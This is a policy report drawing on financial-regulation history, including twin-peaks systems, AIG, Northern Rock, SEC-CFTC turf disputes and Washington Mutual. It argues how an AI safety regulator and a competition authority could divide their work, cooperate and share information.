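| United Kingdom | 2013 | Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and, since 2015, the FCA |
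| South Africa | 2018 | Prudential Authority, inside the central bank | Financial Sector Conduct Authority | Competition Commission |

Large Dutch groups such as ING sold banking and insurance together. The euro had also taken most monetary policy away from the Dutch central bank, leaving it room to supervise. Britain split up its single regulator after it failed to spot the weakness of several banks, starting with Northern Rock in 2007. South Africa's banks had come through 2008 well, and its Treasury worried more about high charges and poor treatment of customers. But it left a separate regulator in charge of consumer credit, so different conduct authorities still oversee a bank's loans and its insurance sales.

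None of the four gave competition enforcement to the authority responsible for soundness, the closest financial equivalent of an AI safety regulator. Britain gave it to the conduct authority. Australia later gave ASIC a duty to consider competition but left enforcement with the ACCC.

### What the reviews found

Official reviews of the Australian system are mixed. In 2003 the Financial Sector Advisory Council described the financial system as resilient after five to ten years of turmoil abroad. That was generous, because HIH, one of the country's largest insurers, had collapsed in 2001 owing up to A$5.3 billion more than it could pay. A royal commission found that APRA had missed warning signs but did not blame it for the collapse. In 2019 another royal commission, on misconduct in banking, criticised ASIC for negotiating with banks when it should have taken them to court, but recommended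 keeping twin peaks.

The most relevant finding for AI came from Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, in 2018. APRA, the prudential regulator, had limited how much banks could lend on some kinds of mortgage, to keep the housing market from overheating. The banks responded by raising interest rates on those mortgages, including for existing borrowers, and made more money. The limit may well have made the financial system safer, but customers paid for it, because every bank was under the same limit and none could win customers by lending more. The commission thought that none of the financial regulators was defending competition and wanted the ACCC, the competition regulator, to do so.

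It is hard to credit or blame the structure of supervision for how countries fared in the 2008 crisis, because there are few cases and they differ in many other ways. Supporters of twin peaks often cite the crisis, in which no Australian bank failed. But Australia had other advantages, including Chinese demand for its minerals and banks that mostly lent at home. The Netherlands also had twin peaks, and its government spent €16.8 billion buying the Dutch businesses of Fortis, including its share of ABN AMRO, and put another €10 billion into ING. Singapore had a single integrated authority and lost no banks.

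Godwin and Schmulow favour twin peaks, but they also think successful coordination between its authorities probably depends more on the regulators' culture than on the legal mechanism they use. They find it significant that no country had abandoned the design when they wrote, although the oldest example was then only about twenty years old.

### How boundaries create gaps

AIG is the standard example of a company that outgrew its supervisor. It was one of the world's largest insurers, with about $1 trillion in assets, and it owned a savings bank that made up far less than one per cent of the company. Under American law, owning that bank put AIG's parent company under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), an agency set up to supervise savings banks.

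AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary of the insurer AIG, sold credit default swaps, contracts that paid out if a bond or loan went bad. By 2007 these covered more than $500 billion of debt, including nearly $80 billion of securities built largely from mortgages. State insurance supervisors had power over AIG's insurance companies but not over this subsidiary, and in 2000 Congress had exempted most such contracts from oversight by the securities and futures regulators. That left the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had the authority to examine the subsidiary but no staff with much experience of derivatives. Its director, John Reich, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's exposure was. The government lent AIG $85 billion that month, and its commitments eventually reached about $182 billion.

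People draw two lessons from AIG's rescue. One is that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had the power to oversee the company but lacked the skill, so the division of responsibilities put AIG under the wrong supervisor. The other is that Congress created the gap when it exempted AIG's derivatives contracts from most regulation. Both are true, but a better supervisor might not have caught the problem. The Federal Reserve and the national-bank supervisor oversaw Citigroup, which held similar mortgage securities and also needed a rescue. AIG also had losses outside derivatives, including roughly $20 billion that its life insurers lost on a securities-lending programme that state supervisors had the power to examine.

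Under twin peaks, a gap in supervision can also occur within a single firm. London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019 after about 11,600 people had put £237 million into its bonds. The FCA had authorised the firm for other activities, and the firm used that approval in its advertising, but selling its own bonds did not need FCA permission. FCA staff set aside warnings for that reason. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge who investigated for the government, concluded that the FCA should have looked at the firm's whole business.

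Legislators could easily repeat this mistake with AI. A regulator might examine every model a lab sells but be unable to see a stronger model that the lab uses only in-house, perhaps to do its own research. The public would assume that someone was supervising the lab.

### Lenders that chose their regulator

American banks could choose their supervisor by choosing a state or national licence, and the supervisors relied on fees from the banks they oversaw. In January 2004 the national-bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, declared that state laws against abusive mortgage lending did not bind national banks. JPMorgan Chase, HSBC's American bank and Bank of Montreal's Chicago subsidiary then swapped state licences for national ones. Arthur Wilmarth, a banking-law scholar, estimated that these switches brought about $1 trillion in assets under the Comptroller's supervision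 and raised its fee income by about 15 per cent.

In March 2007, Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender, with about $200 billion in assets, switched supervisors from the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The Washington Post later reported that the OTS had promised to regulate its mortgage lending less strictly. The OTS needed fees from large institutions, and one savings bank, Washington Mutual, was already paying more than a tenth of the agency's budget.

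Countrywide's switch cannot have caused its collapse, because it had made most of its bad loans by then and the mortgage market was already falling. The option to switch probably did more harm earlier, though that harm is harder to measure. An examiner who knows a bank can leave and take its fees along has a reason to go easy on it. Congress accepted this argument in 2010, when it abolished the OTS and barred most banks under a formal enforcement order from changing supervisor.

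### Overlap as a second pair of eyes

Overlap between authorities can be useful, even if firms have to answer the same question twice. The best evidence comes from state-licensed American banks, many of which federal and state examiners take turns examining on a fixed schedule. In 2014 the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared federal and state examinations of the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the order of examinations was set in advance, this difference is hard to explain by the condition of the banks. Banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones.

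State authorities are sometimes tougher than federal ones. In August 2012 New York's Department of Financial Services accused Standard Chartered, a British bank, of hiding $250 billion of transactions with Iran. Federal agencies were investigating the same conduct but had not yet acted. The bank settled with New York for $340 million within about a week, and paid the federal agencies and the Manhattan district attorney another $327 million in December. The same department now houses New York's AI oversight office.

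A 2004 rule by the US Comptroller of the Currency removed a check on national banks. State officials who had been pursuing abusive lenders could no longer enforce state lending laws against these banks, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later criticised the federal agencies for doing too little in the states' place.

Overlapping responsibilities help only if both authorities can see the same thing. AIG had dozens of supervisors around the world, but most saw only one piece of the company. Hong Kong's two regulators both had an interest in banks' securities sales, but one supervised the sales and the other relied on that supervision.

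### Competition powers for British regulators

Britain has gone furthest in letting industry regulators enforce competition law. Eight of them share this power with the CMA, including the FCA, the telecoms regulator Ofcom, the energy regulator Ofgem, the rail regulator and the aviation regulator. The CMA described how they divide up cases in guidance written in 2014, just before the FCA joined the scheme in April 2015:

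1. An authority with reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement tells the other authority within 15 working days, even if it does not plan to act.
2. The two discuss which of them is best placed. They consider who knows the industry, who has dealt with the firms before, whether the case spills into other industries and whether the CMA wants to set a precedent. Neither may open a formal investigation until they have settled this.
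3. They normally agree within two months of a complaint. If they can't, the CMA decides.
4. The chosen authority runs the case, and the other may not use its own powers on it. They keep consulting and may lend each other staff.
5. The CMA can still take the case over, if it thinks that would promote competition for consumers, until the investigator sends the firms its provisional findings.

As of its *Review of the competition concurrency arrangements* (2024), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had never used its power to take over a competition case from a sector regulator. It had raised concerns about consistency several times, and the regulators had resolved them through discussion.

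The FCA's first infringement decision under competition law shows the benefit of giving an industry regulator competition powers. When a company sells new shares, asset managers submit confidential bids, which the company uses to set the price. During two share sales in 2015, managers at competing firms told each other, one to one, what they were willing to pay. In February 2019 the FCA fined Hargreave Hale £306,300 and River and Mercantile £108,600, and gave a third firm, Newton, immunity under the competition leniency programme. Because the FCA had both sets of powers, it could also fine a Newton fund manager £32,000 under financial services law, as its *Anti-competitive conduct in the asset management sector* explains. But the investigation took three years, according to Linklaters' *FCA makes its first enforcement decision under competition law*, and the firms' fines totalled less than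 £500,000.

The CMA's review concluded that sharing powers with industry regulators probably leads to more enforcement than leaving everything to the CMA. Industry regulators made eight infringement decisions in the ten years after reforms in 2014, compared with two in the ten years before. This comparison overstates the effect of the reforms, because three of the eight decisions came from the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator, which did not have the powers before 2015. The other regulators went from two decisions to five. The CMA was also reviewing a system that it leads, and it admitted that it could not be certain of its conclusion. The figures also leave out much of the FCA's work, including 59 letters asking firms to deal with specific concerns and 44 more to raise awareness of the law. The FCA reported that many of the letters changed firms' behaviour faster than an investigation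 would have.

Regulators have since made little use of these powers. In the year to March 2026, only two of the eight regulators used them, and neither they nor the CMA made an infringement decision in a regulated industry, according to the CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026). The FCA opened investigations that March involving PayPal, Mastercard and Visa. CMS's *UK competition law enforcement* (2025), a law firm's study of cases since 2000, found that regulators in every shared industry tend to use their wider regulatory tools instead.

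The British government wants to change some of this. An industry regulator can currently refer a market to the CMA for an in-depth investigation, and the CMA must accept. Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed changes to the competition regime* (2026) explains that under proposals from January 2026, the regulator could only recommend a review, and the CMA could decline. Regulators could also take over policing the remedies that the CMA imposes in their industries, which the International Center for Law & Economics thinks would risk duplicate oversight. Giles and Daniels report in *Pushing ahead* (2026) that the government included a Competition Reform Bill in its legislative programme on 13 May. In July it proposed letting a specialist tribunal, rather than the CMA, hear appeals against industry regulators' decisions on matters such as price controls. Clifford Chance's *The UK government's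 proposed competition law reforms* (2026) calls that change largely sensible. A separate bill, still before the House of Commons in late November, would merge the Payment Systems Regulator into the FCA so that firms deal with fewer overlapping bodies.

### Would an AI safety regulator neglect one of its jobs?

British experience suggests that an AI safety regulator with competition powers would probably neglect competition. Critics told the CMA that regulators' other duties crowd out competition work, and that a regulator is reluctant to prosecute firms it needs to work with every day. Ofgem has around 1,500 staff and still found it hard to keep enough competition specialists. When energy prices soared, it had to move staff to deal with the emergency, and an AI safety regulator would face emergencies too.

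The nearest precedents are the two British regulators that combine safety with competition powers. The rail regulator made no infringement decisions in ten years, although it accepted binding promises from firms in two cases and carried out three market studies. The aviation regulator made one decision, about parking at East Midlands Airport. These low numbers do not prove neglect, because the aviation regulator's competition powers cover airports and air traffic control but not airlines, and a railway offers fewer opportunities for cartels than a bank does.

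Ofcom did better, with three of the eight infringement decisions. Its ordinary work includes deciding whether telecoms companies have market power, which takes the same skills as a competition case. AI safety work takes different skills. Being good at getting a model to misbehave in a test does not particularly help someone work out whether four labs have fixed a price, so an AI safety regulator with competition powers would probably resemble the rail regulator more than Ofcom.

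Regulators can also neglect safety or stability when politicians care more about competition. Ofgem encouraged new companies to enter Britain's household energy market with little capital. When wholesale prices rose in 2021, nearly 30 suppliers failed, and other households paid about £2.7 billion to cover the cost. The CMA itself accepts in its review that firms could enter at low risk to themselves and considerable risk to the sector. A safety regulator told to help small AI developers catch up would face the same temptation to be lenient about their safeguards.

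In *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Smakman and Davies (2024) conclude from medicines and finance regulation that secondary goals such as innovation and competitiveness can compromise safety without bringing the public much benefit. Competition is a different goal from competitiveness. A regulator told to make its country's industry competitive may end up protecting the biggest local firms, while one told to consider competition would ask whether a safety rule shuts small firms out. Any AI safety regulator's remit should include that question, because a costly testing rule is the kind of barrier that Ferguson, the FTC chairman, has warned about.

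Giving one authority responsibility for both AI safety and competition would avoid disputes over boundaries, but its officials would probably favour one responsibility over the other, as Michael Taylor warned about finance. The FTC and the European Commission already come close to this arrangement, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether either had traded some safety for competition or the reverse. Separate authorities have to argue over such trade-offs, which leaves a partial written record.

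AI should probably have separate safety and competition authorities, with competition enforcement left to the latter. The safety regulator should have to consider how its rules affect competition and to report suspected cartels to the competition authority by a deadline, as British regulators do. This division would complicate joint safety work, because a safety regulator without competition powers could only ask the competition authority to tell firms that it will not pursue a useful project. Regulators with those powers can tell firms themselves, as the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator did in January 2026 for a shared pricing model in a new payments scheme, with the CMA's agreement.

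### Could labs choose their overseer?

AI labs cannot switch supervisors the way Countrywide did, because the main AI laws apply regardless of where a company holds its licence. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, and the European Union's covers models that they put on its market. A lab that moved its head office from San Francisco to Texas would still have to comply with both, and could escape them only by giving up many paying customers. A lab can still delay a European release or release a weaker model there, but it loses money if it does.

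Labs can shop around more easily when testing is voluntary. A lab that dislikes the findings of the US testing centre or Britain's AI Security Institute could take its next model to the other, or to neither. The institutes would lose no fees, but they would lose the access to models that they depend on. Like the OTS, they therefore have a reason to avoid upsetting the firms they examine. Britain's legislative programme for 2026 contained no AI bill (SCL, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026), so testing there is unlikely to become mandatory soon.

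The other route is to change the law so that only the preferred overseer is left. In 2004, a federal agency set aside state lending laws for national banks, so the banks did not have to persuade the states to relax them. A federal AI statute that overrode California's and New York's could do the same for labs. If it created a strong national regulator, one good rulebook might be better for the country than several weak ones. If it only removed the state laws, it would leave labs with the voluntary testing centre and the FTC.

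Funding a regulator through fees would be particularly risky in an industry this small. If half a dozen leading labs split the fees equally, each would pay about a sixth of the budget, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid the OTS. Legislators could avoid this risk by funding the regulator from general taxation, or by setting the fees in law so that a lab owes them wherever it is based.

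## Making the authorities work together

A safety regulator and a competition authority need a way to handle cases that concern both. Financial regulators have used four tools for this, often several at once. A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement, usually not legally binding, about who does what and when the authorities will talk. A statutory duty to cooperate makes part of such an agreement legally binding. Under joint rule-making, neither authority can issue a rule on a shared subject until both have adopted the same text. A standing council brings the heads of the authorities together regularly.

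| Tool | What it takes to set up | If one authority ignores it | Financial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Signatures | Usually nothing happens | Britain's three authorities, 1997 to 2013 |
| Statutory duty to cooperate | Legislation | Parliament or an auditor may criticise it | Australia since 2021 |
| Joint rule-making | Legislation, then years of drafting | There is no rule | US definitions of swaps, 2012 |
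| Standing council | An agreement or a statute | The others can object but rarely overrule it | Australia's Council of Financial Regulators |

Memorandums of understanding between authorities are easy to set up and very common. Britain was relying on one in 2007, when Northern Rock suffered the country's first retail bank run since Victorian times.

### Northern Rock and the three-way memorandum

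In 1997 the British government decided to move bank supervision from the Bank of England to the new Financial Services Authority (FSA), the integrated regulator that it abolished after the crisis. The FSA, the Bank and the Treasury agreed a memorandum on how they would protect financial stability together. The version in force in 2007, HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2006), divided the work like this:

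- The FSA supervised individual banks and dealt with those in trouble, for example by helping to find new capital.
- The Bank of England looked after the stability of the system as a whole and carried out any emergency lending.
- The Treasury was responsible for legislation and answered to Parliament. It had no operational responsibility for the other two authorities and was not to be involved in their activities.

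Officials from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA met monthly in a Standing Committee, which the Treasury chaired. The chancellor, the Bank's governor and the FSA's chairman met only in exceptional circumstances. The FSA and the Bank decided whether a problem was serious enough to tell the Treasury about, but only the chancellor could authorise an emergency loan.

Each of these rules is sensible enough, but together they put nobody in charge. The FSA supervised Northern Rock, but the Bank had the money to lend it. The Treasury chaired the committee but could not give orders to either. The memorandum mentioned arrangements for choosing a lead authority for a particular problem, but named no leader. No authority had special powers to take over a failing bank and keep its deposits available.

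Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, got only about 22 per cent of its funding from ordinary savers and most of the rest from financial markets, which froze on 9 August 2007. Milne and Wood (2008), in *Shattered on the Rock*, use evidence given to Parliament to reconstruct how the authorities responded. Northern Rock warned the FSA on 13 August. Officials from the three authorities discussed it the next day, and the governor and the chancellor both knew by 15 August. But the chancellor, the governor and the FSA's chairman did not meet about it until 3 September, three weeks after the warning.

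During those weeks a large high-street bank considered buying Northern Rock and wanted to borrow perhaps £30 billion to do it. The governor, Mervyn King, later described the request as "one pretty vague telephone call" that came from the FSA. King had legal advice that such a loan would be state aid under European competition law. He and the chancellor, Alistair Darling, concluded that they would have to offer the same terms to every bidder, and the approach went no further. The European Commission, which decides what counts as state aid, had no seat on the Standing Committee. In an emergency, an AI safety regulator could likewise have only its own lawyers' reading of competition law to rely on, unless the competition authority is already involved.

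The authorities then planned to announce an emergency loan from the Bank on Monday 17 September. The BBC reported the loan on the evening of Thursday the 13th, and by the next morning customers were queuing outside branches. Deposit insurance fully covered only the first £2,000, so withdrawing money was completely rational, as Campbell (2008) points out in *The run on the Rock and its consequences*. The run stopped after Darling guaranteed all Northern Rock's deposits on the Monday.

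The *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, called this "a significant failure" of the three-way arrangements and said they lacked a clear leadership structure. The committee of MPs thought the authorities should have finalised and announced the loan within hours of deciding on it, and criticised senior officials for not planning the deposit guarantee in advance. But it put most of the blame on Northern Rock's directors, and said the FSA had systematically failed as the bank's supervisor.

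Eddie George, King's predecessor as governor, went further and said the three-way system was not to blame. According to The Herald, he saw Northern Rock as an extreme case of dependence on wholesale markets, although he thought the relationship between the Bank and the supervisors had perhaps weakened since the two were split. He was right about why Northern Rock ran out of money, but poor coordination probably played a larger part in the run itself, since a guarantee announced alongside the loan would have removed most savers' reason to queue.

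The authorities had known about some of these weaknesses for years. According to the NAO, Britain's public spending watchdog, they identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing institution in 2004 but did not treat the work as a priority. The Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding for Financial Stability* (2006) nevertheless called the original agreement "robust and effective". *BoE management was ill prepared for economic crisis, minutes show* (Haughton, 2015) recounts that on 12 September 2007, the day before the BBC's report, the Bank's executives told its governing body that recent events had proven "the sense and strength of the tripartite framework". By April 2008, according to HuffPost UK, the Bank's minutes suggested that the same framework was not workable enough for managing a crisis. Authorities that get on well in quiet times are poor judges of whether their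 arrangements will work in an emergency.

In 2009 the Labour government proposed turning the Standing Committee into a council. MPA's *Treasury calls for clearer responsibilities* reported that the Treasury Committee thought this largely cosmetic. By then the three authorities had stopped sharing their consultation papers on reform with one another, according to UK Parliament (2009).

The next government wrote the authorities' crisis duties into law. Under the *Financial Services Act 2012*, the Bank must formally notify the Treasury when there is a material risk that a rescue will need public money, and the Treasury can in some circumstances direct the Bank. The authorities still have a memorandum, but Parliament decided what it must cover, including each body's role in a crisis. An AI safety regulator and a competition authority would benefit from a similar rule. The law should require the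 safety regulator to contact the competition authority when a serious incident seems to need joint action by several labs.

### The turf conflict between the SEC and the CFTC

The Northern Rock authorities each left the lead to someone else. The main American market regulators have more often had turf conflicts, disputes over which authority has power over a firm, product or question. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stocks and bonds, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In 1974 Congress gave the CFTC exclusive power over futures on almost anything. A year later the CFTC approved futures on government-backed mortgage securities, and the SEC objected that securities were its responsibility. When the SEC approved options on the same securities in 1981, a Chicago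 futures exchange sued the SEC and won.

By the time of the ruling, SEC chairman John Shad and CFTC chairman Philip Johnson had reached a compromise. Under the Shad-Johnson accord, the SEC would regulate options on stocks and stock indexes, and the CFTC would regulate futures on broad indexes. They did not settle who should regulate futures on the shares of a single company, partly because the SEC feared that traders would use them to get around its rules on insider trading and borrowing. Instead, they agreed to ban these single-stock futures temporarily. Congress wrote the accord into law in a 1982 act, and the ban lasted 18 years.

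Congress lifted the ban on single-stock futures in December 2000, but trading began only in November 2002, after the agencies had written joint rules on matters such as how much collateral traders must post. London's futures exchange had launched its own single-stock futures in January 2001. The harm done by the ban is hard to estimate, because these futures never became popular in the United States, and the last exchange devoted to them closed in 2020. Perhaps investors had never much wanted them, or perhaps traders had got used to substitutes during the 18-year ban.

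Another product shows more clearly how the conflict hurt investors. In 1989 American stock exchanges began trading index participations, which let small investors buy a stake in a whole stock index. Futures exchanges sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that the product was a future as well as a security, so stock exchanges could not offer it. Toronto's stock exchange listed a similar product, an exchange-traded fund, in 1990, but American investors had to wait until 1993 for one. Such funds now hold trillions of dollars.

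After 2008 the delays affected safety too. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress divided the market for swaps, the type of contract behind AIG's collapse. The CFTC got most of them, while the SEC got those tied to a single company, loan or security. Congress told the agencies to write the basic definitions together within about a year, and they took two. The CFTC began registering swap dealers at the end of 2012, but the SEC did not require its dealers to register until late 2021. AIG's contracts on mortgage securities were closer to the SEC's part of the market, so the slower half of the reform covered the kind of business that had brought down AIG. Turf conflict was not the only reason for the SEC's delay, since it had dozens of other rules to write, but splitting the market allowed registration to start nine years later in one half than in the other.

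Joint rules take longer to make when more agencies have to agree. A December 2022 law gave nine federal financial agencies two years to set common data standards. The SEC did not adopt them until June 2026, according to Traders Magazine's *SEC Establishes Joint Data Standards* (2026).

### The 2026 truce

On 11 March 2026 the SEC and CFTC signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which replaced one from 2018. They promised to reject a "turf war" mentality, tell each other early about planned rules, coordinate examinations of firms that both regulate, and consult at the start of any enforcement investigation where their powers might overlap. But the agreement creates no legally binding obligations, and each agency shares information at its "sole discretion". The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, listed turf wars, duplicate registrations and differing sets of rules as the problems to solve,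 according to A&O Shearman's *SEC And CFTC Enter Memorandum Of Understanding To Promote Cross Agency Collaboration* (2026).

Progress so far is modest. On 26 June the agencies jointly asked for public comment on their collateral rules (Newsfile, 2026). Traders whose positions in the two markets offset each other may have to post collateral for both, which ties up money without making anyone much safer. The agencies had already asked a narrower version of the question in 2020. In October the CFTC proposed its own framework for crypto trading with borrowed money, which Law360's *CFTC Floats Framework For Crypto Cos. Offering Leverage* describes as an attempt to use existing powers in the absence of legislation. This is consistent with the agreement, which allows each agency to act alone, but it means that firms cannot rely on the agreement to produce one set of rules.

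The agencies also describe their shared aim as a "minimum effective dose" of regulation. Two authorities can cooperate closely in order to regulate less, so close cooperation does not prove that the public is better protected.

A safety regulator and a competition authority would have less to fight over than the SEC and the CFTC, because they ask different questions about the same conduct. But the Shad-Johnson accord is still a warning, because the SEC and CFTC chairmen banned a product when they could not agree who should regulate it. If a safety regulator and a competition authority cannot agree whether labs may run a shared testing programme, cautious lawyers will treat it as banned even though neither authority has banned it. Any agreement between the two should therefore include a deadline for an answer and a rule for what happens if the deadline passes.

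### Australia's duty to cooperate

Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, and its conduct regulator, ASIC, also had a memorandum for many years. Kenneth Hayne, the retired judge who led the 2019 royal commission on misconduct in banking, did not think that was enough. He recommended a law requiring each regulator to cooperate with the other, share information as far as practicable, and notify the other whenever it believed a breach within the other's responsibility might have occurred. He also wanted them to review their memorandum every two years and report on it annually. Parliament wrote the duty into law in December 2020.

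The duty to notify is the most useful part of this arrangement because it applies even when the other authority does not know enough to ask. For example, if a competition authority reviewing a merger found an email showing that a lab had skipped a safety test, it would have to tell the safety regulator, as far as confidentiality law allowed.

If a safety regulator had to tell the competition authority about every release date mentioned in an incident report, labs would soon write less useful reports. Legislators could avoid this by requiring notification only when the regulator has reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement, the test British regulators already use for reporting suspected cartels to the CMA.

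### Councils and the missing competition advocate

Hayne's duty does not cover the ACCC, Australia's competition authority. The ACCC is also not a full member of the Council of Financial Regulators, where the central bank's governor meets the heads of APRA, ASIC and the Treasury. The council has no legal powers and works by consensus. The ACCC joins some of its discussions, and in 2024 the government asked the council to consult the ACCC in a review of small and medium-sized banks.

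The Productivity Commission, which criticised APRA's mortgage limits in 2018, wanted the government to make the ACCC a competition advocate. The ACCC would examine how proposed financial rules would affect competition and make the case for it before the rules took effect. It would have no veto, so regulators could still put stability first, but they would have to hear its objections first.

This role would suit AI well. A competition authority could ask whether a small developer can afford a proposed safety test, or whether a new reporting rule will make labs tell each other their plans. The role would cost little, though a safety regulator in a hurry might treat the competition authority's advice as a formality. Publishing the advice would make it harder to ignore. The safety regulator should have the same right to give advice when the competition authority investigates a joint safety project.

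In the United States, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, partly to watch for risks that fall between agencies. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the SEC and the CFTC. The federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the FTC, have no seat. The council can put a large non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision, as it did with AIG in 2013. It can also recommend a rule to a member agency, which must adopt it or explain in writing why not.

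The council used this comply-or-explain power in 2012, after the SEC's chairman failed to win enough votes to reform money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The council published proposed recommendations that November, and the SEC adopted its own reform in 2014. The pressure probably helped, though the SEC's membership had also changed. The council did less well with large non-bank companies. A court threw out its decision on MetLife in 2016, and by late 2018 the council had released all the other companies it had designated.

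Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is a closer model for AI because the competition authority, the CMA, helped to found it. The CMA, the data protection regulator and the telecoms regulator Ofcom set it up in 2020, and the FCA joined in 2021. It has a small staff and publishes an annual plan of joint work. In 2024 it started a trial service that gave companies one informal answer to questions involving more than one regulator. A House of Lords committee asked in 2021 for a statutory duty to cooperate, but the government did not create one.

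The forum's members have also handled a conflict much like the one between AI safety and competition. Google planned to remove the cookies that advertisers use to track people across websites, which would have improved privacy but might have hurt rival advertising firms. The CMA worked with the data protection regulator, which let them hear each other's objections directly. In 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding promises from Google about how it would make the change. Google later gave up the plan, so nobody knows whether the promises would have protected both privacy and competition.

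A good council for AI would give the competition authority a full seat, as the British forum does, unlike the American council, where nobody represents competition. It would also have a comply-or-explain power like the American council's, because the British forum has no power to press a reluctant member.

### Auditing cooperation

Authorities tend to overrate their own cooperation, so someone else has to check it. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed an earlier attempt by the SEC and the CFTC to harmonise their rules. It asked them for clearer goals and regular progress reports. Under their 2026 agreement, the two agencies review their cooperation themselves. In 2012 the GAO also asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council to keep better records of its closed meetings, because outsiders could not tell how it reached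 decisions.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) assesses countries' financial systems, including how supervisors cooperate, and compares them with international standards. These assessments let countries learn from one another, but they happen years apart and can miss serious problems. In 2006 the IMF thought the outlook for Ireland's financial system was positive, but two years later the government had to guarantee its banks' debts.

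Australia followed another of Hayne's recommendations and created a permanent body, the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority, to judge how effective APRA and ASIC are. It reviewed selected parts of ASIC's work in 2022 and of APRA's in 2023. Parliament has since reduced the authority's reviews from every two years to every five, which would be far too slow for AI.

AI oversight has no long record for auditors to use, so they would need a few simple measures from the start. These four would catch most of the failures described above:

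| Indicator | How to count it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days to answer a request | Median and slowest times from request to full answer, with urgent requests listed separately | An authority can send a quick, empty reply |
| Requests refused | Share of all requests, separating legal obstacles from choices | Officials stop asking when they expect a refusal |
| Matters neither authority took up | Cases that each authority closed because it thought the other was responsible | Authorities may not record what they turn away |
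| Joint projects abandoned on legal advice | Confidential reports from labs to the auditor | Labs that want an exemption have reason to exaggerate |

Competition authorities' response-time targets should depend on the danger. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, so two weeks is too long for a competition authority to tell labs whether they may discuss a fix. Routine questions about a research project can wait longer.

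Matters that neither authority took up are harder to find because they have no case file. Both authorities would have to log every complaint and incident report they turn away, with the reason, so that an auditor could compare the two logs. If the FCA had logged the warnings its staff set aside about London Capital & Finance, an auditor might have seen the pattern before the firm collapsed.

Abandoned projects are the hardest to count honestly. A lab should tell the auditor who would have taken part, what they would have shared and which law worried its lawyers, but it would not have to hand over the legal advice itself. The auditor could then describe the project to the competition authority without naming the labs and ask whether it would have objected. If not, fear of the law stopped a lawful project that clearer guidance might have saved. If the authority would have objected, the lawyers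 were right to advise against the project, and the remaining question is whether the law should change.

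## Sharing confidential information between authorities

A duty to cooperate achieves little if one authority can refuse to show the other its files. American bank supervisors fought over such access in the case of Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $307 billion in assets. In September 2008 it became the largest bank ever to fail in the United States.

### Washington Mutual

The bank's main supervisor was the OTS, which also oversaw AIG's parent company. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured the bank's deposits, so it would have to repay savers if the bank failed. Congress had given the FDIC the power to examine any insured bank when necessary for insurance purposes. In 2002, however, the FDIC signed an agreement with the other supervisors, who worried about duplicate examinations. The FDIC promised to rely on the main supervisor's work as far as possible and generally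 to send its own examiners only where a bank posed "heightened risk".

The FDIC had to show that a bank was in trouble before it could examine it. A bank met that test if it was short of capital or scored 3 or worse on the supervisors' five-point scale, where 1 is best, and the main supervisor set the score. The FDIC could also ask to join an examination at a deteriorating bank, but the main supervisor could object. In its Senate testimony, *Examining the Role of Regulators in the Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), the FDIC called this circular, because it often wanted to examine a bank to find out whether it was in trouble.

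Until 2005 the FDIC also supervised a smaller bank with the same owner, and the two agencies got on well. Then the smaller bank merged into Washington Mutual, which was moving from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages into much riskier ones, and the FDIC had to ask for access:

- In 2005 the OTS told the FDIC for the first time that its staff should not take an active part in examinations. It also kept them away from Long Beach Mortgage, a subprime lender that belonged to the bank's parent company.
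- In 2006 Washington Mutual moved to a new headquarters, and for four months the FDIC's resident examiner had no desk there and no access to the electronic library that the bank kept for its supervisors. On 1 September the OTS refused to let the FDIC join an examination. It gave way on 10 November, after the dispute reached both agencies' head offices, but insisted that every FDIC request go through its own lead examiner.
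- In 2007 the OTS let FDIC examiners in but would not let them read the mortgage files, because it considered that an examiner's job and not an insurer's.
- In 2008 it complained that nine FDIC examiners were too many, and refused the mortgage files again.

The OTS's own examiners had found many problems at Washington Mutual. Thorson (2010), the Treasury's inspector general, testified in *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson* that they made 545 findings about the bank from 2003 to 2007. Other counts use different dates and definitions. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) reports nearly 500 serious deficiencies from 2003 to 2008, and The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* reports more than 500 from 2004 to 2008. Yet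 the OTS rated the bank 2, a healthy score, until February 2008 and never took formal enforcement action. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's budget, and the OTS's director called the bank a "constituent".

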